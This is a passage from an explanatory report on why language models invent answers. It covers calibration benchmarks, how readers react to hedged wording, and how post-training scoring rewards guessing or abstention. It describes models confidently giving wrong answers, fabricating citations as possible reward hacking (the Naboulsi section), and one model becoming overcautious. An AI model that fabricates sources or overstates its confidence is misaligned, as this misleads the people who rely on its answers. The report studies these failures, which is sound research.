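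The researchers then added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know". Most of the stubborn errors became admissions of uncertainty, and stubborn errors fell from 36 to 4 per cent of all wrong answers. On average, the detectors missed half of the stubborn errors that remained, but this figure is only a rough guide because performance varied widely between detectors.

On average, the detectors gave their highest scores to questions on which the models openly expressed doubt, and readers need the least help with those. Detectors that used the network's internal activity did better on stubborn errors than those that relied on the wording of the answer. This suggests that as models learn to abstain when their probabilities are spread out, repeated sampling will fail to expose a growing share of the remaining invented answers.

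### Whether stated confidence tracks accuracy

A user can ask the model how sure it is. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models this way on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models did better than the human tester. More reasoning and larger size generally helped, but newer models weren't always better than older ones.

The benchmark uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 90 per cent confidence scores 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. If it stated 60 per cent instead, it would score 0.24 with the same answers.

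Several models scored worse than a baseline of random guesses with matching confidence, but random guessing can score well. If each question has four options, someone who guesses at random and always states 25 per cent confidence scores 0.19, which is better than the score of the calibrated model that is right 60 per cent of the time. The score depends on how predictable a model's errors are as well as how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so a good score alone doesn't make a model useful.

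Most answers express certainty in words, if at all. If a model used "perhaps" differently from a person but consistently, an experienced user could learn its meaning. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling further answers and counting how many did not contradict it. They then averaged this figure over all the model's sentences containing a particular hedge, and checked how well the average predicted its confidence in new sentences with that hedge.

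| Model | Average error on the same kind of task | Average error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 |

An error of 0.26 is large on a confidence scale of 0 to 1. A user who had learned how much confidence GPT-5's "probably" indicates on one kind of question would often misjudge it on another. Gemini's errors are smaller, but its hedges all had nearly the same average confidence, so readers can learn little from which one it uses.

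Most of the models ranked their expressions in a similar order across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these models, the presence of a hedge is more informative than its wording.

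Training models to reason doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven models on five datasets and found that reasoning training alone did not bring their wording closer to their internal confidence. Different ways of estimating internal confidence also gave different results for the same text, so a model may have no single level of confidence for its wording to match.

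Social setting also affects how models express uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different settings, having them answer, for example, as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. The models almost always expressed some uncertainty to the monarch, while in a neutral setting most usually expressed it only in words, only in numbers, or not at all. How well their expressed confidence matched their accuracy also changed sharply between settings. People hedge more with superiors too, so the models may have learned this from human writing, but the change doesn't help the user judge whether an answer is right.

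### How readers respond

Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI system's answer to each. They had to choose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on answers with openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90 per cent of the time, and on those with plain openings such as "The answer is" about as often. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90 per cent of the time. So people take a plain statement as a confident one, and trust a model even when it doesn't claim to be certain.

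In a follow-up, participants saw whole answers over 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on it. When only wrong answers were hedged and only right ones came with assurances, participants made the right decision 97 per cent of the time. Another group saw five wrong answers with strong assurances during the first 20 rounds, and made the right decision 76 per cent of the time in those rounds. The wording was reliable again in the later rounds, but the confident errors had damaged this group's trust in it, and their decisions were right only 86 per cent of the time.

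The wording of a hedge also affects how people respond to it. In a 2024 experiment by S. S. Y. Kim and colleagues with 404 participants, described by Chen and colleagues, first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to agree with the system and improved their accuracy. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Individual words can also be vague. Ulmer and colleagues report that studies of human communication have found people using and interpreting "possible" for probabilities from 17 to 89 per cent.

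Confident advice can also make readers less willing to admit their own ignorance. Marcoccia and colleagues (2026) gave participants AI advice that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. In one of their five experiments, participants declined to answer 44 per cent of the time without access to the advice, but only 3 per cent of the time with it. In a version without rewards for accuracy, participants' confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale while their accuracy fell.

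People notice the tone when they are looking for errors. Müller and colleagues had 193 people try to provoke hallucinations with their own prompts, then rate the answers from −1 to 1. The answers averaged 0.34 for factual accuracy but only 0.09 for avoiding a deceptive presentation. Nobody checked the answers against the facts, so these figures measure impressions. Most users aren't looking for mistakes. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the second International AI Safety Report found that people often follow wrong automated advice because they overlook signs of error or assume the system knows better.

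For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested the tone of current chatbots by asking leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main misinformation about the sensitive civic topics in the test. But the answers sometimes changed from day to day or presented outdated rules and figures as current.

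A Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, describes some of the chatbots' errors. On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. On some days several chatbots correctly said that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, and on other days they said 2022. On 4 August Gemini gave a wrong figure for migrants arriving by small boat in the first half of the year, because it took the total up to 1 August and subtracted the arrivals in July but not those on 1 August.

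These errors are mostly outdated facts and a slip in reasoning, so they are little evidence of how often chatbots invent facts. But they do show that chatbots can sound just as sure when they make other kinds of errors. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said the answers came in the same confident tone whether they were right, out of date or about something that had not happened yet.

### Lie, bullshit, confabulation or guess

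People who confidently give wrong answers are usually lying, bluffing or mistaken. Some researchers defend each of these words as a description of what models do, but the words imply different things about what a model represents when it invents an answer.

To lie, a speaker must believe that the statement is false. A model can recognise a fact without being able to recall it, so it isn't necessarily lying when it gives an answer it would reject on checking. In Davidson and colleagues' test, GPT 5.4 often gave wrong basketball scores, although it would probably have rejected many of them if asked to check. Kazei found that a small model's refusals rarely concealed a correct answer. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, it has no true date to conceal.

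The model could still be lying about its certainty when it flatly states an answer it gives a probability of 1 in 365, but only if its uncertainty influences its choice of confident wording. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that uncertainty and wording are only loosely connected, and Chen and colleagues' small models used flat wording before anyone had trained them to please a user.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to avoid it. Hicks and colleagues (2024) argue that "bullshit" describes language models better than "hallucination", which suggests that a model misperceives something. The word fits the pretraining loss, which has no term for truth. It fits trained models less well, because many of them have internal signals that separate true statements from false ones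 and familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and these signals can change what the models write. "Bullshit" also applies equally to a correct birthday and an invented one, since the same training produced both. It is a criticism of how models are made and doesn't explain why they invent some answers and recall others.

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander prefers the word "guess" to "hallucination". He compares a model to a student who writes "Thomas Edison" for every question about an inventor, because a small chance of a mark is better than none. Most students would be too embarrassed to make up a whole essay with false citations, but embarrassment doesn't stop a model. On this view, models invent answers by default, and we need to explain why they ever stop.

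The comparison fits the evidence from repeated sampling, since a model with no information about a birthday gives a different date each time, but it is less accurate about training. Alexander writes that training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones. That is true of an exam without negative marking but not of pretraining, where a model that favors one random date has a higher average loss than one that gives all dates equal probability. The model still states a single date because sampling has to pick one and because later training rewards answers.

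Alexander also argues that the model knows its guess is probably wrong. The essay's evidence is that features related to deception become active during a hallucination, but it gives no source for this. An earlier draft called the inventions lies, but friends talked Alexander out of the word because the model has no better answer to offer. Kazei looked for a feature that marks invention in Qwen and found none, although the search could have missed one.

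"Confabulation" implies that the speaker fills a gap in memory without noticing it. Models do fill gaps when they fall back on typical values or famous names. But when the probabilities are spread over many dates, or a probe can detect an unfamiliar name, the network contains a sign that something is missing, so "guess" is the better word. "Confabulation" suits inventions that a model repeats in every sample with high internal confidence, where its probabilities look the same as they would for a learned fact.

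## What post-training adds: rewards for answering and for admitting ignorance

A model asked for an electrician's birthday can give a date or answer "I don't know." A base model predicts what people usually write, and people who write about birthdays usually give a date. In post-training, developers score or compare the model's answers, which can teach it to admit ignorance but can also teach it to guess, often unintentionally.

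### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Under binary scoring, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

and its expected score for abstaining is 0. It should therefore answer whenever p is above zero. Someone who guesses 365 unknown birthdays can expect to get one right, which beats the score of zero for 365 honest admissions of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the model believes about the question, as long as at least one possible answer might be right.

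Reinforcement learning makes guessing more common when a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. Suppose a model abstains in half of its attempts at a question and guesses in the other half, and one guess in ten is right. Guesses earn 0.10 on average and abstentions earn 0, so the average reward across all attempts is 0.05. Many training methods compare each attempt with the average for the same question. Because 0.10 is above that average and 0 is below it, training makes guessing more probable, even though most guesses are wrong.

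A question about a birthday the model has never seen creates hardly any such pressure, because almost no guess earns a reward. Models probably learn to guess on questions where guessing often works, then do the same elsewhere. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) reports a similar effect. Standard reinforcement learning cut models' refusal rates by more than 80 per cent, which made them more likely to answer unanswerable questions. Replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable mathematics problems restored much of the models' willingness to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

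Benchmark scores also shape models indirectly, because developers use them to choose training data and methods. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, an invented answer may score higher than admitting ignorance, because the ten-point scale assigns 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations.

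Results from two small OpenAI models show how much an accuracy score can leave out. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, one of which asks when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, with an instruction to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

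By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better than GPT-5-mini, but it made nearly four times as many errors. When both were told to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher than o4-mini, which scored 20.2 per cent. Most of GPT-5-mini's abstentions seem to have been sensible. When it answered almost everything, its abstentions fell by about 62 percentage points but its correct answers rose by only about 6, so it was probably right on fewer than one in ten of the questions it would otherwise have declined.

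### Making wrong answers cost something

Suppose a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention still scores zero. The expected score for answering is then

p − L(1 − p),

which is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L). A model that wants the highest score should answer when its chance of being right is above this threshold and abstain when it is below.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Chance of being right needed to answer |
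|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% |
| 1 | above 50% |
| 3 | above 75% |
| 9 | above 90% |

A grader can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention instead of penalising errors. If an abstention earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, the model should again answer only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues use this version in their prompts because they consider it easier to understand.

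The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the error could do. Inventing the expansion of an acronym usually does little harm, while overstating a lift's weight limit could do a great deal. When a model should abstain depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. OpenAI's guidelines rank a wrong answer lower but don't specify by how much.

### Stating the scoring rule in the prompt

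Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which are prompts that include the scoring rule along with the question. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams with different marking schemes.

They tested the idea in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They wanted to know which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple consistency check. In this check, the model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers agree. The user gets the first answer if they agree; otherwise the model abstains.

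The table shows results for prompts that didn't mention scoring. The wrong-answer figures are each model's score without a penalty minus its score with a one-point penalty.

| Model | Correct without check | Correct with check | Wrong without check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
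| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors from three of the models and a third from Claude. But it also withheld some correct answers, so every model's accuracy fell. A developer who cared only about the accuracy score would have rejected the check.

With the scoring rule in the prompt, the check improved every model's score, whether or not errors carried a penalty.

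| Model | No penalty, without check | No penalty, with check | One-point penalty, without check | One-point penalty, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The conflict with accuracy disappeared partly because the check changed. When the prompt included the rule that errors carried no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers if they disagreed, instead of abstaining. This is reasonable, but the gains in the no-penalty columns therefore come from a different procedure than the one that had lowered accuracy. A one-point penalty would have favoured the original check for all four models even if the prompt had not included it. So the penalty is enough to make abstention worthwhile, and stating the rule lets the same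 model do well on tests with different penalties.

Stating the rule had an effect even without the check. Claude's accuracy rose from 37 to 46 per cent when it was prompted to guess, and Grok's score with a one-point penalty for errors rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The models nearly always abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four models without the check scored below the zero they would have got by abstaining on every question.

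This experiment didn't train any models, so it shows which methods the scoring rules favour but not what models would learn if developers adopted those rules. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, one of the companies whose training choices are at issue. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary prompts have an advantage because real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be.

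### What happens when users ask for sources

Preference training can also reward invention if the people or models comparing answers don't check them. An invented reference looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't look it up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether this explains why models invent citations. "Reward hacking" means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure, here by making an answer look well sourced when it isn't.

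Naboulsi registered the predictions and the analysis before putting any questions to the models. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third asked for well-known sources, a third asked for real sources that other works rarely cite, and a third had no correct source. For this last group, software searched publication databases and rejected any topic that came too close to an existing title.

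The study used twelve saved versions of open models from three series. Each series began with a base model and continued through training on example responses and preferences, then reinforcement learning. Fabrication rose from 4.8 per cent in the base models to 56.7 per cent after post-training.

The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained models but lowered it in the three base models. The effect of asking was 47.8 percentage points higher in the post-trained models, and still 41.5 points higher when Naboulsi added three more models. One of the added models, a base model with 72 billion parameters, fabricated more when asked for citations, so the rise in post-trained models is better established than the fall in base models.

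Longer answers have room for more citations, which could have caused some of the rise. Naboulsi therefore compared the request for citations with a request for an answer of similar length. The request for citations raised fabrication by 28.4 points more than the request for length did, or by 12.6 points more in the originally registered analysis.

Another registered prediction failed. Naboulsi reasoned that if rewards drive fabrication, post-training should increase it most where the incentive to fabricate is strongest. If models instead fabricate only because they can't retrieve a source, they should behave alike on obscure and nonexistent sources, since they can produce neither. The study didn't find the predicted pattern, and in the larger sample of fifteen models the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. That sample had an 83 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the registered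 size, so the result counts against the prediction without ruling it out.

A positive result would also have been hard to interpret. Fan and colleagues found that models decline to answer more readily when a subject is made up than when it is real but obscure, so models could treat the two kinds of question differently even if no reward had favoured fake citations.

Naboulsi also trained a separate model to compare answers using only surface features of their citations, not whether the cited works existed. It ranked the post-trained models' answers higher 86 per cent of the time, mainly because they had more citations. A developer who rewarded answers this way would favour fabrication, though the study doesn't show that any developer did this.

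Much of the increase could come from models learning to follow instructions. A base model asked for five references may continue with something else, and an answer without references can't contain fake ones. Naboulsi accepts that this is possible, and notes that proving rewards cause fabrication would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

The exact fabrication rates are also uncertain. The model that judged the citations searched the web for them, and its searches became less reliable during the study. It then failed to confirm some real works, so some of the rates are too high. Only one person labelled the answers used to validate the model.

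### How the same training can reduce and increase invention

These results are compatible with the seemingly contrary evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which invented a sport for Michael Batkin when it ran as a base model but declined to answer as an assistant. Post-training can have both effects on one model, because it teaches the model to decline some kinds of question and to give users what they ask for in response to others.

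The form of the request may determine which effect is stronger. A question about Michael Batkin contains an unfamiliar name, which strengthens Haiku's tendency to decline. A request for five papers on climate change contains only familiar words, since any unfamiliar names would appear in the answer. Nothing in the prompt triggers a refusal, and the model has also learned to answer such requests with a list of five. Haiku's answer about Andrej Karpathy fits this explanation, since the name was familiar but Haiku couldn't recall a paper.

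No one has tested this explanation on the models in Naboulsi's study. If it is right, the models should decline more often when asked about a named but nonexistent paper than when asked for papers on a familiar topic, even if they can recall no real paper in either case.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Training a model on more correct answers can make it less accurate if it didn't learn those facts in pretraining. Suppose the training examples include an electrician's correct birthday, which the model never learned. The model can lower its loss on this example by memorising the date, but it can also learn more generally to give a specific date when asked about an unfamiliar person.

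Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They sorted factual questions by how reliably a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, its errors on other questions rose roughly in proportion to the number it had learned.

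Stopping training early avoided much of this damage, because by then the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. The most useful examples were facts that the model could already recall some of the time. Such examples train a model to retrieve what it has already stored, which fits the evidence that models store many facts they can't reliably recall.

*FLAME* (2024), a study of how to train models to follow instructions without making them less accurate, found that training a model on more accurate text can make it invent more. The researchers trained a model to write biographies, using either its own writing or text from a version with access to retrieved documents. The documents made the second text more accurate, but they supplied facts that the model didn't have in its parameters, so it learned to write about details it couldn't recall.

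*FLAME* also found that rewards for helpfulness tend to favour long, detailed answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong. Its method avoids teaching the model new facts and adds a separate preference for accurate answers. Compared with standard training, it raised accuracy on a biography test by 5.6 points without making the model worse at following instructions.

### Preferring accurate claims

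In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues had a model write several biographies of the same person, split each into separate claims and estimated what share of them were true. They then trained the model to prefer the biographies with a larger share of true claims.

They scored the claims in two ways. The first was to check each claim against Wikipedia. The second was to turn the claim into a question, ask the model that question repeatedly and measure how often it gave the same answer. The second method needs no reference text because it relies on models being more consistent about facts they have learned. It would therefore also reward an error that the model repeated every time.

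At best, the trained models made 58 per cent fewer factual errors in biographies and 40 per cent fewer in answers to medical questions than the chat version of Llama 2 at the same size, 7 billion parameters. The test topics were not in the training examples, so the model must have learned something general. It is more likely to have become better at choosing claims it had good support for than to have learned new facts about the people in the test. If so, a user may get a more accurate biography with fewer obscure details.

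### Training models to refuse

Meta used a more direct method for Llama 3, which it describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its aim was to teach the model to recognise what it knew rather than to add knowledge. The steps were roughly as follows:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining text and have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
2. Have the model answer the question several times without the passage.
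3. Have Llama 3 compare each answer with the passage, and judge both whether it is correct and whether it is informative.
4. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, write a refusal and use it as the training example.

This procedure targets invented facts even when the correct fact appeared in the training text, because it tests what the model can recall. Its effect may still be visible in Meta's later models, since Llama 3.2 3B refused much more readily than the small Qwen model in Kazei's test.

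Refusal examples can also train a model to decline questions that it could answer by reasoning. Reasoning helps models recall stored facts, so developers who test a model without it may label some of these questions as unanswerable.

Models can also become too cautious in general, as Gemma 4 12B did with some of Brzezinka's well-known names. A drop in invented facts therefore means little unless the number of correct answers is also reported.

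### Reinforcement learning with rewards for doubt

Developers can change the rewards in reinforcement learning so that abstention is sometimes the best choice. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With this penalty (L = 1), a model should answer only when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, TruthRL reduced hallucinations by 28.9 per cent across four sets of factual questions, and it improved both Qwen and Llama models.

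The drawback of training with a fixed penalty for wrong answers is that the model becomes equally cautious with everyone. It should withhold an answer with, say, a 40 per cent chance of being right, which a doctor might not want but someone trying to remember the name of a film probably would.

Instead of making the model choose between answering and abstaining, developers can have it state how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give the usual point for a correct answer but subtract the Brier score of the model's stated probability. If the answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected reward is

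p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The expected reward is highest when q equals p. If an answer is 60 per cent likely to be right, the expected reward is 0.36 when the model states 60 per cent confidence and 0.27 when it states 90 per cent.

When the stated probability is accurate, the formula simplifies to p². The model therefore still does best by choosing its most probable answer, and gains nothing by choosing one that is predictably wrong. Damani and colleagues report much better calibration with no loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions not used in training.

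But p² is never below zero, so this reward doesn't encourage the model to decline. The model would still do best to name a date when asked for a birthday it doesn't know, and to state a probability of about 0.3 per cent. That answer is useful only if the user sees the probability and takes it into account.

### Accuracy and abstention in the models of late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis devised to compare models on both recall and abstention. The net score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, with no penalty for declining. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a model that always declined would score 0.

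When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest net score. It answered 53 per cent of the questions correctly, but had a "hallucination rate" of 88 per cent.

That rate is easy to misread. It is not the share of all the model's answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

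hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted).

Suppose two models each give 10 wrong answers to 100 questions. The first gets 60 right and declines 30, so its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25 per cent. The second gets 80 right and declines 10, so its rate is 10/20, or 50 per cent. The second model's rate is twice as high, although it makes the same number of errors and answers more questions correctly. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it lacks the right answer, so it has to be read alongside the model's accuracy.

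Version 1.1 came out in October 2026, with 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. It left out questions that had become too easy. The table compares the model with the highest net score and the model with the highest accuracy. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the rounded scores that Artificial Analysis publishes.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
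|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 70% | about 22% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but when it couldn't get a question right, it usually gave a wrong answer, while Gemini 4 Carbon usually declined to answer. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate of all the models, at 4 per cent.

Which of the two models is more useful depends on how heavily wrong answers count against them. Claude's share of correct answers is about 9 percentage points higher than Gemini's, but its share of wrong answers is about 17 percentage points higher. If a correct answer earns one point, Claude scores higher unless a wrong answer loses more than about half a point.

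A developer can make a model decline to answer much more often, and so invent fewer facts, without lowering its overall accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. These scores don't show which changes in training were responsible.

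Some headline scores now give models credit for declining to answer, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10 per cent in the company's main index, and the absence of hallucination a weight of 5 per cent. Even the smaller weight can make guessing lower a model's total. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 earns 6 points for accuracy and 2.5 for avoiding hallucination, or 8.5 in total. If it guesses on ten of the questions it had declined and gets five right, it earns 6.5 points for accuracy, but its hallucination rate rises from 50 to 71 per cent and its total falls to 7.9.

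### Whether better incentives can solve the problem

*Incentives or Ontology?* (December 2025) argues that changing the incentives cannot eliminate hallucination. It holds that transformers represent associations between words rather than the world itself, so they have to continue with something plausible where the training text is sparse. The paper proposes a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks claims against outside information and makes the system abstain when it can't confirm them.

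Rewards can't supply missing facts. If an electrician's birthday was never in the training text, no scoring rule will teach it to the model. Kalai and colleagues use unlisted birthdays as an example of questions that will remain unanswerable.

But a model can abstain without knowing the missing fact. "I don't know" is a plausible continuation too, and training can make it more probable. The model needs only some internal sign that it lacks the answer, and training that connects this sign to abstention. The consistency check removed most errors from three leading models without any outside information, and GPT-5-mini declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a transformer has to invent something whenever it lacks a fact.

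The objection is stronger for errors that carry no such sign. If a model confidently gives the same wrong answer in every sample, a consistency check will approve it, and a penalty for errors gives the model no way to tell that question from one it can answer. Training may help it find weaker signs in its internal activity, but people will probably still need an outside source to detect some inventions. The Licensing Oracle could catch these, but only where its sources cover the claim, and it would have to reject or leave unchecked any true statement they don't contain.
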